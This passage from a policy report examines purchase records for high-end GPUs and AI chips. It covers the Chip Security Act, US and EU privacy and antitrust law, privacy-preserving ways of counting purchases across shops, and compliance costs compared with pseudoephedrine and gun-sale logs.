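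The provision most relevant to purchase logs, in the enforcement section, would let Commerce keep an export registry of covered chips that lists each one's location and current user. Commerce could require anyone involved in making, selling or distributing an exported chip to supply the information. Commerce would not have to create the registry, and the text has no rules on how long the agency could keep the data or who could search it.

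Huizenga's text also softens the reporting duty in the original bill, which would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. Under the new text, Commerce's final rule "may" require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after they have had reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

The requirements would have almost no effect on American retailers. An earlier version, published by the House China Select Committee, defined covered chips by their export classification, which on its face would have included the RTX 5090. The June text excludes products that companies don't design or market for data centers. Under another provision, nothing in the text directs Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States. A distributor shipping H100 servers to Malaysia would have to change its practices, but Micro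 Center could sell Marta a card just as it does now.

A front company could exploit this gap by buying servers in Ohio and secretly shipping them abroad. An export triggers the duty to install a security mechanism, and smugglers don't tell the seller that they are exporting. Commerce might argue that the domestic seller was "involved in" the sale of an exported chip and must supply information, but the department would usually discover the export only after losing track of the servers.

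The industry and some lawmakers disagree about whether the location checks are practical. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment.

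The bill's chances have improved quickly. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers moved in July to put three export-control measures into the defense bill and that China's government objected. An undated letter described by American Compass says the three provisions were reportedly already in the Senate's version. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval needed and that leaders expected to release the combined bill within days. The measures were not yet law, and their final wording could differ from the June text.

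### European data protection

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs one of six legal grounds for every use of personal data. Two of these are consent and "legal obligation". If a law required shops to log GPU buyers, a shop could rely on that obligation and would not need the buyer's consent. The law would have to serve a public interest and be proportionate to it.

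Only EU law or the law of a member country counts as a legal obligation here. A distributor in Germany couldn't send its customers' names to Washington just because an American rule required it. Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act seems to have been written with this in mind, since it requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries with data privacy laws.

The GDPR also requires data minimization, which means collecting only the data needed for the purpose. To trace a graphics card, a shop needs the serial number, the date and enough detail to identify the buyer. Micro Center's request for both a phone number and an email address is harder to justify. So is storing a scan of the whole license, since European chemical sellers record the document's number instead.

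The Court of Justice of the European Union has been especially strict about laws that make companies store data on everybody. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU law that made telephone and internet companies keep records of practically all communications for between six months and two years. The Court accepted that the records could help fight serious crime, but objected that the law covered people with no connection to crime and set too few limits on access. In later cases, it rejected similar national laws, including a German one with retention periods of only four or ten weeks. It does allow general retention of call and location data for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable.

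Those records show whom people contact and where they go, so the rulings don't automatically forbid a purchase log. Two cases about identifying phone users are closer to a purchase log. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police had the serial number of a stolen phone and wanted the names of people who had activated SIM cards in it. The Court of Justice considered this a minor intrusion that investigating ordinary crime could justify. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, accepted a German law requiring phone companies to record the name, address and birth date of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card.

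The Court of Justice's main ruling on bulk transfers concerns airline passengers. An EU law from 2016 makes airlines send passenger records to a government unit in each country, which checks them for signs of terrorism and serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court upheld the system but limited it severely. Governments may use the data only for terrorism and for serious crimes with an objective link to air travel. They may apply the system to all flights within the EU only if they face a real terrorist threat. They can't keep every passenger's data for five years, and to keep a passenger's data beyond six months they need objective evidence that the passenger poses a risk.

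The Court also required staff to review every automated match before acting on it. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviews found that at least five out of six people identified by the software were false matches. Software used to look for smugglers among millions of GPU buyers would probably also produce a high share of false matches.

### Two imaginary laws

Suppose the United States and an EU country each consider the following two laws:

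| | Shop log | Daily upload |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Cards with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more | Every GPU |
| Record | Name, ID number, model, serial number | The same, plus address |
| Who holds it | The shop | A government database |
| Retention | Five years | Ten years |
| Search | By serial number, with a subpoena | By name or serial number, without a subpoena |

The shop log would probably survive a constitutional challenge in the United States. *Shultz* supports the duty to keep the record, and the subpoena gives the shop a chance to object, as *Patel* requires. Marta would have little chance of challenging a request for her entry. The main obstacle is that no statute clearly authorizes the log, so Congress would have to pass one.

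The GPU log would also have a good chance in the EU, because it covers few products and records little about each buyer, and because a search by serial number resembles the one in *Ministerio Fiscal*. The government would still have to justify keeping records for five years, since sellers of explosives precursors keep theirs for only 18 months. It could point out that a GPU remains useful for several years, and that officials may not find a smuggled one until long after the sale.

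Whether the government could require the daily upload is a close legal question in the United States. The government could cite *Whalen*, which allowed a central list of patients despite weak evidence that the list helped. Retailers would cite *Airbnb* and argue that the government was taking their customer lists. They would also ask why it needed the name of someone buying a $200 card that anyone may export to most countries. The retailers have the better argument if the law covers every GPU, but a court could easily decide differently if Congress limited the law to controlled models and set strict rules on security and access.

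The daily upload would probably be unlawful in the EU. It would cover millions of people with no link to smuggling and keep their data for ten years, much longer than the period the EU's Court of Justice rejected for airline passengers. The government would also have to show that a less intrusive measure wouldn't work. That would be difficult while most documented smuggling involves large server orders, which the government could monitor without collecting gamers' names.

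A quantity threshold would help the daily upload in both places. For example, shops might report only buyers of more than ten controlled cards in a month. But the government would also need to see smaller purchases to catch someone who split an order between shops, which would bring back most of the data the threshold was supposed to leave out.

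## Pooling buyer data across shops

A yearly limit on GPU purchases, like the monthly limit on pseudoephedrine, would work only if somebody joined the records of different shops. Four kinds of organization could do so:

| Who joins the records | Closest existing system | What it can count | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | DEA's pill-press reports | Every reported sale | Sales that sellers don't report |
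| Private company that state law makes shops use | NPLEx, for pseudoephedrine | Every sale in covered shops, before it happens | States without such a law |
| Industry group that shops join by choice | Credit bureaus | Sales by members | Shops that stay out |
| Payment networks | The card code for gun shops | Card payments, but not products | Cash, and buyers with several cards |

A government database is the hardest of these to defend in court if it covers ordinary buyers. NPLEx shows that a private company can run the database under limits and access rules set by legislators. A voluntary database needs no legislation, so shops could start one soonest, but a smuggler could buy from shops that hadn't joined. Its members would also face laws on consumer reports, privacy and competition without a statute requiring them to share the data.

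### When a shared record leads to a refusal

The Retail Equation, a California company, advises US chains on whether to accept returned goods. Its former parent, Appriss, also ran NPLEx until Equifax bought that business in 2021. When a shopper brings something back, the software looks up earlier purchases and returns under the same ID or payment card, then shows the cashier whether to approve the return, warn the shopper or refuse. According to its *Was your return denied?*, the company recommends a warning or refusal about 1% of the time.

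The Retail Equation (2022) says that it does not pool data and that its software considers only the shopper's history with that retailer, which can include the retailer's affiliated brands. Shoppers who sued the company claimed otherwise in *Hayden et al v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al* (2020), alleging that 13 chains, including Best Buy, which sells GPUs, sent it customer data. A later version of the complaint alleged that the scores also drew on information about shoppers' relatives, their social media and other people in the store at the time.

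The shoppers relied partly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law on "consumer reports", which companies supply to help others decide whether to lend to, insure or hire someone. In *Shadi Hayden v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ruled that the return scores were not consumer reports. A shop considering a return isn't lending the shopper anything, and it already has the shopper's money. The shoppers argued that they were therefore giving the shop credit, but the judge answered that the Act concerns a consumer's eligibility for credit, not a shop's.

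A court might rule differently on a refused sale. Marta isn't asking for credit if she pays cash for a GPU, but the Act also covers reports that meet a "legitimate business need" in a transaction the consumer starts, and her purchase seems to fit that description. The 2022 ruling barely discussed that wording. According to CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade group, the same judge had called the Act's application to return scores "a matter of first impression" in an earlier ruling. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already applies the Act to companies that tell shops whether to accept a customer's check. One of them, Certegy, paid $3.5 million in 2013 to settle charges that it had broken the Act.

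Regulators haven't treated the question as settled for returns either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lists the company in its directory of consumer reporting companies, and its page *The Retail Equation* explains how shoppers can get a free report and dispute errors.

A shop's report about its own dealings with Marta falls outside the Act, so the problem comes from pooling. If the Act covered a GPU pool, a shop that refused her because of it would have to tell her so and name the company that ran it. The FTC has charged companies with failing to give such notices, according to its *Credit Reporting*. Once notified, Marta could see her record and dispute it, though a risk score would be much harder to challenge than a count of cards bought, which she could easily check against receipts.

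The court dismissed the shoppers' claims under the California Consumer Privacy Act because the act lets individuals sue only over security failures, and the chains had sent the data on purpose. But California officials can enforce the rest of the act, including the right to opt out of the sale of personal data. If shops gave their records to a pool in return for access to other shops' records, that exchange might count as a sale. A smuggler could then opt out, unless a law required shops to contribute.

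The judge allowed the claim for invasion of privacy to proceed. She or he noted that courts usually regard sharing customer data for business purposes as routine, but thought that scoring people by their relatives and companions could be highly offensive. At that stage, the court had to assume that the allegations were true. A pool that counted only a buyer's own purchases, and told buyers it was doing so, would be much less exposed to this claim.

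### The card code for gun shops

Payment networks already connect purchases at different shops, although their records show little about what people buy. They give every merchant a four-digit code for its line of business. Gun shops used to share codes with sporting goods stores and miscellaneous retailers. In 2021, Amalgamated Bank asked the International Organization for Standardization to create a separate code for gun shops, which approved code 5723 the next year.

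Supporters hoped that banks would notice unusual spending and warn the police. Opponents feared a registry of gun owners. In the House debate in the Congressional Record for July 14, 2026, Representative Maxine Waters described the man who killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016. He had opened six credit card accounts in eight months and spent more than $26,000 on guns, ammunition and similar items shortly before the attack. He had previously averaged $1,500 a month. Waters conceded that nobody knows whether the code would have led a bank to report him. If the six accounts were at different banks, each bank would have seen only part of his spending, just as each shop sees only part of what a buyer purchases.

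The code identifies the type of shop, not what the customer bought. Visa has said that merchant codes don't show it individual products, according to Jenner & Block's *Big Businesses Caught in the Crosshairs*. Bank of America's *MCC 5723 Guns and Ammunition* (2025) states that the code generally applies to shops whose largest source of revenue is guns, accessories and ammunition. But in New York, a sporting goods store that sells any ammunition also gets the code, so a tent bought there is recorded under the same code as a purchase at a gun shop. In California, where the state already records gun and ammunition sales, a legislative analysis said the argument that the code could prevent violence "seems specious".

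The card networks agreed to use the code, then paused in 2023 because states were passing contradictory laws. Fortune (2024) reported that 17 Republican-led legislatures had banned or limited it by mid-2024. Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation's *Merchant Category Codes & Firearm Purchases* now lists 20 states that forbid it and three (California, Colorado and New York) that require it. Arizona's governor vetoed bans in 2025 and May 2026, according to NRA-ILA's *Arizona* (2026).

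Card networks apply the credit-card code for gun sellers only in the three states that require it, according to Cat Outdoors' *The House Just Banned the Credit-Card Code That Flags Gun Buyers*. A dealer from one of those states needs a different code for sales at a gun show outside them.

Congress has not settled the dispute. On July 14, 2026, the House voted 221–201 to pass H.R. 1181, which would forbid the code nationwide and override the three states' laws (House Republican Cloakroom, *Tuesday, July 14th, 2026*, 2026). The Senate's version was then in committee with no hearing scheduled. John Boch, a gun-rights campaigner who supports the bill, said it would not get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate (Barker, *Supporters say House action protects gun-owner privacy*, 2026). A rival bill, *H.R. 7133*, would stop states from banning the code (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

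A merchant code would be even less useful for identifying GPU buyers. A $7,000 payment at an electronics store could be for an RTX 5090 or for a television and two laptops. Payment data might help investigators follow someone they already suspect, but it can't be used to enforce a limit on GPU purchases.

### What competitors may tell each other

Competing shops that pool customer data can break antitrust law if the exchange helps them raise prices or divide up customers. The closest precedent is from the cement trade, where contractors in the 1920s could reserve cement at a fixed price for a particular building job, often from several makers at once. If the price rose, a contractor could take the full amount for the job from each maker and use the surplus elsewhere. No maker could detect this from its own deliveries, so the makers' trade association collected information on whether contractors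 were buying more than a job required, according to Quimbee's *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States*.

In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court held that sellers could gather and share information that let each of them individually prevent fraudulent purchases. Shops that pooled GPU sales records would look for the same pattern, but the cement makers were protecting themselves from fraud, whereas a smuggler pays the shop in full. Shops would take a greater legal risk if they also agreed to refuse everyone on a shared list, since a court might call that a boycott. They would be safer if a statute set the limit.

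Sharing sales figures can help competitors raise prices even when customers' names are left out. In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court accepted an exchange of summarized data on past sales that left out purchasers and current prices. But the Justice Department recently settled a case against Agri Stats, which collected data from meat producers and allegedly helped them raise prices and cut output, according to American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*. If Micro Center could see how many RTX 5090s a rival had sold that morning, it would know when it could safely charge more.

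US agencies offer little current antitrust guidance. The FTC and Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked the public what new guidance should cover, including data sharing. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the agencies had earlier suggested that properly structured exchanges of technical data on cyber threats were unlikely to be a problem. A GPU pool could reduce the antitrust risk by returning only "allow" or "refuse" to each shop, without revealing where the earlier purchases took place.

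The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), a case about banks in Spain sharing a register of borrowers. It ruled that such a register generally does not restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the lenders can't identify each other from the data, and all lenders can join on equal terms.

### Joint responsibility in the EU

Under the GDPR, organizations that together decide why and how to use personal data are "joint controllers". Shops that set up a pool of GPU buyer data would probably qualify. They would have to agree on who tells buyers about the pool and who handles requests to see or correct a record, and make the main points of the agreement available to buyers. Marta could take her request to any of them. If a breach of the GDPR in running the pool harmed her, she could claim the full damages from any shop that shared responsibility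 for the breach.

A shop can't avoid these duties by never looking at the pooled data. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took on people they visited, the Court of Justice held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data.

Without a law requiring the pool, the shops would probably claim a "legitimate interest" in preventing illegal exports and have to show that buyers' interests did not outweigh it. Refusing buyers automatically could also be a problem, because the GDPR restricts automated decisions. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The rule might not apply to gaming cards, since being unable to buy one is less serious than being unable to borrow, but a refusal could be more serious for a business that needs the card than for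 a gamer.

### Counting purchases without sharing names

Pooled records need to show when the same person buys again, but they don't need to show who that person is. One option is to replace each license number with a hash, a string of characters that a standard formula calculates from the number. The same number always gives the same hash, and nobody can run the formula backwards to recover the number.

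But anyone can hash every possible license number and compare the results with the database. If license numbers have two letters and six digits, there are 26² × 10⁶ = 676 million of them, and a gaming GPU can calculate billions of common hashes a second. Marta's new card could reverse the whole database almost instantly. Hashed names are no safer, since an attacker can start by hashing the names on public voter lists. New York City made this mistake when it released data on 173 million taxi trips with hashed license numbers. In 2014, a software engineer recovered the numbers within hours.

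Websites protect passwords by adding different random characters to each one before hashing it. That doesn't work here, because Marta would get a different hash at every shop and the pool could no longer add up her purchases.

A keyed hash mixes in a secret key that only a custodian holds. Suppose the limit is two cards a year and Marta's license always produces the tag 7F3A:

| Date | Shop | Tag | Earlier purchases | Answer |
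|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 10 | Dayton | 7F3A | 0 | Allow |
| March 4 | Columbus | 7F3A | 1 | Allow |
| May 20 | Cincinnati | 7F3A | 2 | Refuse |

The Cincinnati shop learns that Marta has reached the limit, but not where she bought the other cards. A thief who steals the custodian's table without the key can't test guessed license numbers against it. The custodian can still test guesses, and it sees the license numbers directly if shops send them in plain form.

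Two bodies can share the work so that neither has both the key and the counts. A cryptographic method called an oblivious pseudorandom function then lets the key holder help make Marta's tag without seeing her license number. With unrealistically small numbers, it works like this:

1. The Dayton shop's software converts her license number into 4 and picks a random secret, 3. It calculates 4³ = 64 and sends the key holder the remainder after division by 23, which is 18.
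2. The key holder raises 18 to the power of its key, 5, and returns the remainder, 3.
3. The shop cancels its own secret by raising 3 to the power 4, which gives 81 and leaves 12. (This works because 3 × 4 is one more than 11, and the remainders of powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps.)
4. The shop sends the tag 12 to the body that keeps the counts.

Calculating 4⁵ directly also leaves 12, so every shop gets the same tag for Marta whatever secret it picks. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work backwards. The key holder should still limit each shop's requests, or a dishonest employee could test millions of license numbers.

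Coded data can still be personal data under EU law, but the Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that it may not be for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The body that holds only the counts might benefit from that ruling, but the shops would not, because they know their customers.

Private set intersection lets shops find the customers they have in common without giving their records to a custodian. Suppose Marta buys from shops in Dayton and Columbus, and both represent her by the number 4. Each shop raises 4 to the power of its own secret number, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder. Dayton's secret is 3, so it gets 18, and Columbus's is 5, so it gets 12. The shops swap these results, and each repeats the calculation on the number it receives, using its own secret. Both get 3, so they know they have a customer in common. Someone who bought only in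 Dayton would produce no match.

The Cincinnati shop would then have to compare its list with each of the other two. Three shops need three comparisons in total, but a thousand shops would need 499,500. The basic method also finds shared customers without adding up how many cards they bought. More elaborate versions can calculate totals, and Google has used one to measure later spending by people who saw an advertisement. For GPUs, the method would suit a monthly check between a few large distributors better than a decision at the till. The distributors would also need rules against adding guessed names to a list, because any matches would reveal a rival's customers.

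All of these methods miss straw purchasers and false IDs, as NPLEx often did, because each ID stays within the limit. A buyer who shows a passport instead of a license also starts a new count unless the system can link the two documents. Looking for shared addresses, payment cards or companions might expose a group of hired buyers, but it would require the kind of data about other people that allowed the privacy claim against The Retail Equation to proceed.

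### Leaks and other uses

A list of people who own $7,000 graphics cards would be useful to burglars, especially if it included addresses. Even a government that means to protect such data can expose it by accident. In June 2022, California's Justice Department launched a website of gun statistics that let visitors download the personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for concealed-carry permits. A pool that stored only tags and counts would expose much less if it leaked.

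Encryption gives less protection against organizations that hold the keys. During the pandemic, many German restaurants recorded their guests through an app called Luca, and unlocking a guest list required both the restaurant and the local health office. In late 2021, police in Mainz were looking for witnesses to a fatal fall outside a restaurant. The health office obtained the list for them as if a guest had been infected, and the police contacted 21 people. German law allowed this data to be used only for tracing infections, and prosecutors later admitted that the search had no legal basis.

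## Compliance costs and retailer resistance

Recording a sale takes a minute or two for cold medicine and up to half an hour for a gun. Official cost estimates are mostly this time multiplied by millions of customers, and they leave out much of what shops complain about, such as queues and lost sales.

### What the official estimates count

DEA (2006) listed the time and money each store would need to comply with the new pseudoephedrine rules: half an hour to train each employee, half an hour for the yearly certificate, $47.55 for a bound logbook, $200 to $600 for storage, and one or two minutes per sale. It valued the extra checkout time at $73 million to $93 million a year. Customers' time made up about two-thirds of that, because the agency valued an hour of a customer's time at $27 and an hour of a sales clerk's at $11.86.

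The agency assumed that logging one customer's purchase would not delay the next customer. It didn't know how many stores would keep selling the medicine, so it never estimated a total cost. Storage for the 89,000 stores it expected to take part would have cost another $18 million to $53 million, mostly as a one-time expense. Its two estimates of lost sales, $33 million and $117 million, are hard to compare because they imply different market sizes. The agency did not include the cost of a data breach.

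In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed eCollection eComments Requested* (2024), the DEA estimates that the logs, training records and certificates take 727,455 hours a year, down from 4.5 million in 2006. It now allows one minute each for the seller and the customer instead of two, and counts about 20 million sales, 70% fewer than in 2006.

Those 20 million are about half of the country's sales. DEA's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* (2020) starts with 48 million packages and removes 49% of them, because some states already required a log when the federal rule began. Without that deduction, the time at the till in 2019 would have been 1.6 million hours. The official figure therefore measures the burden the federal rule added, not the total burden of logging. No state requires a GPU log, so an estimate for a federal one would have no such deduction.

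The only other cost the DEA lists in 2024 is $157,279, which is what paper logbooks for all those sales would cost. It leaves out the cost of NPLEx, the database that actually checks purchases, because medicine makers pay for it.

Gun forms take longer to fill in. ATF's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed eCollection eComments Requested* (2026) estimates that buyers would spend 5.6 million hours a year on a redesigned Form 4473, at 15 minutes for each of 22.5 million forms. A table in the notice gives only 109,285 hours, but this seems to be a mistake, since it assumes about 546,000 forms. ATF puts other costs at zero and doesn't list the dealer's time separately, although the dealer also has to fill in a page.

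ATF estimates that the existing firearms transaction form, which dealers still use, takes 30 minutes to complete. In *Firearms Transaction Record*, the agency asks to extend the form unchanged while officials consider public comments on the new one.

Dealers also log the guns coming in and going out. PolicyRisk's *Gun Dealers' Record Forms Get ATF Overhaul* reports ATF's estimate that this takes each of 102,555 license holders eight hours a year, which is about two minutes per gun over 22.5 million sales.

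The table puts these estimates on one footing by valuing every hour at $27.31, the DEA's 2020 figure for a customer's time.

| Record | Entries a year | Minutes per entry, all parties | Hours a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoephedrine log, 2006 estimate | 67 million | 4 | 4.5 million | $124 million |
| Pseudoephedrine log, 2024 estimate | 20 million | 2 | 0.7 million | $20 million |
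| Form 4473, existing | 22.5 million | 30 | 11.3 million | $307 million |
| Form 4473, proposed | 22.5 million | 15 | 5.6 million | $154 million |
| Gun dealers' books | 22.5 million | About 2 | 0.8 million | $22 million |

The Department of Homeland Security estimated that its ammonium nitrate register would cost $300 million to $1 billion over ten years, an average of $30 million to $100 million a year. That is a lot for a product with far fewer buyers than cold medicine, but the register involved applications and checks on registration numbers as well as sales records.

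The EU's 2018 impact assessment covers the harm from attacks better than the cost to shops, about which officials had little information. The European Commission cites an estimate that attacks with explosives cost the EU €779 million in 2015 and €586 million in 2016, counting deaths, injuries and property damage. A rule that prevented a tenth of that harm would have saved tens of millions of euros in each of those years. Nobody has a comparable figure for the harm done by one smuggled GPU, so a similar calculation for a GPU log would include an estimate of the cost but not of the benefit.

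### What a GPU log would cost

The same method works for graphics cards:

**yearly cost = sales × (minutes per sale ÷ 60) × hourly wage + shops × fixed cost per shop**

Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the market, counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped worldwide in 2024 and more than 40 million in 2025. The count includes cards inside finished PCs but not graphics built into the main processor. The calculation below uses 40 million and assumes that 30% are sold in the United States.

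No public count exists of cards above the export threshold. They are expensive, so 2% of US sales seems a reasonable guess. The actual share could soon be close to zero if Nvidia has stopped making the RTX 5090, as rumors in October suggested.

The estimate of three minutes per sale allows one minute to record the buyer's ID, as in a pseudoephedrine log, and two to record the serial number, as in a gun dealer's book. The hourly cost is $25 for the clerk's time plus $30 for the customer's. The fixed cost of $500 a year would cover half an hour of training for ten employees, a yearly certificate, and some software and secure storage. The numbers of shops are guesses.

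| | All discrete cards | Only cards above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US sales a year | 12 million | 240,000 |
| Hours at 3 minutes per sale | 600,000 | 12,000 |
| Cost of time at $55 an hour | $33 million | $660,000 |
| Shops | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Fixed costs at $500 per shop | $5 million | $500,000 |
| **Total** | **$38 million** | **$1.2 million** |
| Cost per card | $3.17 | $4.83 |

Covering only the fastest cards would cut the total by 97%. Each entry would cost slightly more, because fewer sales would share the fixed costs, but adding $5 to the price of a $7,000 card is trivial, and less noticeable than adding $3 to a $200 card.

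The cost depends heavily on how long the form takes to complete. If it took 30 minutes, like the existing Form 4473, logging every card would cost $335 million a year and logging only the fastest cards would cost $7.1 million. If it took one minute, the annual costs would fall to $16 million and $720,000.

If one other customer waits three minutes behind each buyer, queues would add $18 million a year in lost time to the cost of the wider log. A shop could avoid much of this by moving the paperwork to a service desk. An online shop would have no queue but would have to pay for remote identity checks.

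For the most expensive cards, retailers have good reason to worry more about losing sales than about clerks' wages. If 2% of the 240,000 buyers gave up because they disliked the form, shops would lose about $34 million in revenue. If shops keep 5% of the price, that is $1.7 million in lost margin, more than the entire cost of the log. The true loss would be smaller because some of those customers would buy another card instead.

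A breach would be rare but expensive. If a database of 12 million buyers leaked, notifying them and settling their claims at $5 per person would cost $60 million, more than a year and a half of ordinary running costs. This is another reason to record fewer people and delete old entries.

### Saving time without losing evidence

Software can make a form quicker to complete, but automatic entries can be less useful as evidence. ATF used to tell gun dealers informally that they could not fill in parts of Form 4473 automatically. It worried that prosecutors would struggle to prove a buyer had lied if the buyer had not entered the information.

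In May 2026, ATF proposed letting gun dealers copy a buyer's name and address from a scanned license or an earlier sale. Buyers would have to certify these details after a chance to review and correct them. They would also still have to answer the questions about criminal convictions and other bars to buying a gun themselves, without software filling in the answers.

A GPU form could follow the same division. Scanning Marta's license would fill in her name and address in seconds, but she would have to read and accept the promise not to export the card, because a prosecutor would need that promise.

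In 2006, the DEA told stores that entered details on a customer's behalf to ask for the name and address instead of copying them from the ID. Asking takes longer, but someone using a borrowed license might get the address wrong.

Removing questions from a form can also improve the record. Gun buyers often misread "county" as "country" on Form 4473, so ATF wants to remove that question and look up the county from the buyer's address. Micro Center could likewise drop the phone number and email address from its GPU form.

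### Avoiding the record

Before the 2005 methamphetamine law, stores could sell pseudoephedrine without federal records if they stayed under 9 grams per transaction. Stores that sold more had to register with the DEA, and only two in the country had done so by 2006. According to the DEA, most stores didn't want to keep records, so the threshold worked much like a sales limit.

A reporting threshold for GPU sales could become a purchase limit in practice. If a shop had to report anyone who bought more than ten controlled cards in a month, many shops would probably refuse to sell an eleventh. The government would then receive few reports, but shops would limit purchases without government enforcement. A small lawful business that needed twelve cards would have to split its order between shops, as a smuggler would.

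Other stores could avoid the log by selling only the smallest packages, which the 2005 law exempts. The DEA expected convenience stores to do this, and each would then pay only about $50, for training and the certificate. A small convenience store sold only $20 to $40 of the medicine a month for lawful purposes, so a logbook and a locked cabinet could cost more than a year's sales.

A computer shop that sells two RTX 5090s a year would face a similar choice. If fixed compliance costs were $500 a year, they would come to $250 per card, and the shop might stop stocking it. Customers would then have to go to a large chain. That would make the log easier to supervise, but small shops would lose business.

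Manufacturers can also change the product. Drug companies reformulated many cold medicines with a decongestant that can't be turned into methamphetamine, and sold the new versions under the same names in similar boxes. One large manufacturer expected to have converted half of its decongestants by January 2006.

Oklahoma's experience suggests that customers quickly switch to exempt products. In the year after the state's 2004 law, sales of pseudoephedrine tablets fell by 35.5%, but sales of gel capsules, which the law exempted, more than doubled, and sales of substitutes rose by 24%. Total sales of cold and allergy products fell only 3.9%, so the industry lost much less than the drop in tablet sales alone would suggest.

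Nvidia already has a substitute of this kind, the RTX 5090 D, a slower version of the RTX 5090 for China. If a log covered only cards above the export threshold, Nvidia could sell the 5090 D to American gamers and spare shops the paperwork. Unlike a new decongestant, the substitute would still be useful to smugglers, because it has about 71% of the full card's total processing performance and its sales would not be recorded.

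### Complying on paper only

The 2005 law made it easier for a store to keep a perfect log without ever checking it. One of its civil penalties applied to a seller who exceeded the daily limit while knowing, "independent of consulting the logbook", that the sale was illegal. A clerk who didn't recognize a returning customer and didn't check the logbook therefore avoided that penalty.

The DEA also dropped an older requirement that chains have a system to detect someone buying at several of their locations. It decided not to make ordinary stores track repeat purchases on the same day, even within one store. The rule therefore produced records that could reveal excess sales but gave stores little reason to check the records for such sales.

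CVS's settlement shows that ignoring a log was still risky. But few retailers are as large as CVS, and most could expect that nobody would ever inspect their logs.

Minor penalties have less effect. ATF found an average of 132 cases a year in which a dealer transferred a gun more than 30 days after starting the background check, and a notice for this violation carries no fine. The number could be low because dealers usually obey, or because inspectors see only a small part of what dealers do.

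The same problem could arise with GPU declarations. A shop that collects a signed form for every RTX 5090 would appear to be complying, even if one person had signed forty of the forms. A law would have to make the shop responsible for what its records show, or require it to connect the till to software that checks them. The software is fairer to the clerk, who can't be expected to remember every customer.

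### Why medicine makers paid for NPLEx

Drug companies paid for NPLEx mainly because they feared that more states would require a prescription for pseudoephedrine, as Oregon had. Police and legislators in many states wanted this requirement once the number of methamphetamine labs began rising again after 2007. The Consumer Healthcare Products Association, which represents makers of non-prescription medicines, opposed the prescription bills and promoted electronic tracking as the alternative. States that passed a law requiring real-time tracking could use NPLEx for free.

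In 2006, the DEA assumed that the market was worth $1 billion a year. In a market that size, losing three-quarters of sales, as happened in Mississippi, would cost $750 million a year, while NPLEx's rate of one block for every 36 purchases would cost less than $30 million. The NPLEx estimate leaves out sales lost because people stopped trying to buy too much, but those would be far smaller than the difference.

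In one of the hardest-fought of these disputes, Kentucky legislators rejected a general prescription requirement in 2012 after heavy lobbying by the medicine makers. They instead tightened the limits on purchases without a prescription to 7.2 grams of pseudoephedrine a month and 24 grams a year. The yearly limit is a closer model for GPU sales records than the federal 30-day window.

Large pharmacy chains generally sided with the manufacturers. They wanted to keep selling the medicine without a prescription, and NPLEx showed their clerks clearly whether a customer had reached the purchase limit. The software was free, though pharmacies still paid for the staff time. In 2011, Arkansas began requiring pharmacists to judge whether a customer had a genuine medical need. This was harder than enforcing a limit because pharmacists might have to refuse customers on the grounds that they didn't seem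 ill.

Tracking was attractive to states because the manufacturers paid for it. GAO later found that it had not reduced the number of meth lab incidents. The manufacturers still made money on every box bought within the limit for a meth lab. An industry that pays for its own controls has a reason to prefer those that reduce its sales least.

Nvidia could easily afford to do the same for GPUs. Logging every card would cost $38 million a year, less than 1% of what Megaspeed alone spent on Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia faces no equivalent threat in the consumer market, because no proposal to ban sales of gaming cards to Americans has a serious chance of success.

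### The chip industry and tracking

The threat is more serious for data-center chips, and the industry has lobbied accordingly. Before lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

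Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Nvidia responded to ideas of this kind with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It worried that any hidden control could also help hackers and would make foreign customers distrust American chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a web page by campaigners for the bill, replies that the text specifically avoids requiring such features. Checking where a chip is doesn't require the power to turn it off, so this part of the dispute is partly about Foster's earlier idea rather than the bill.

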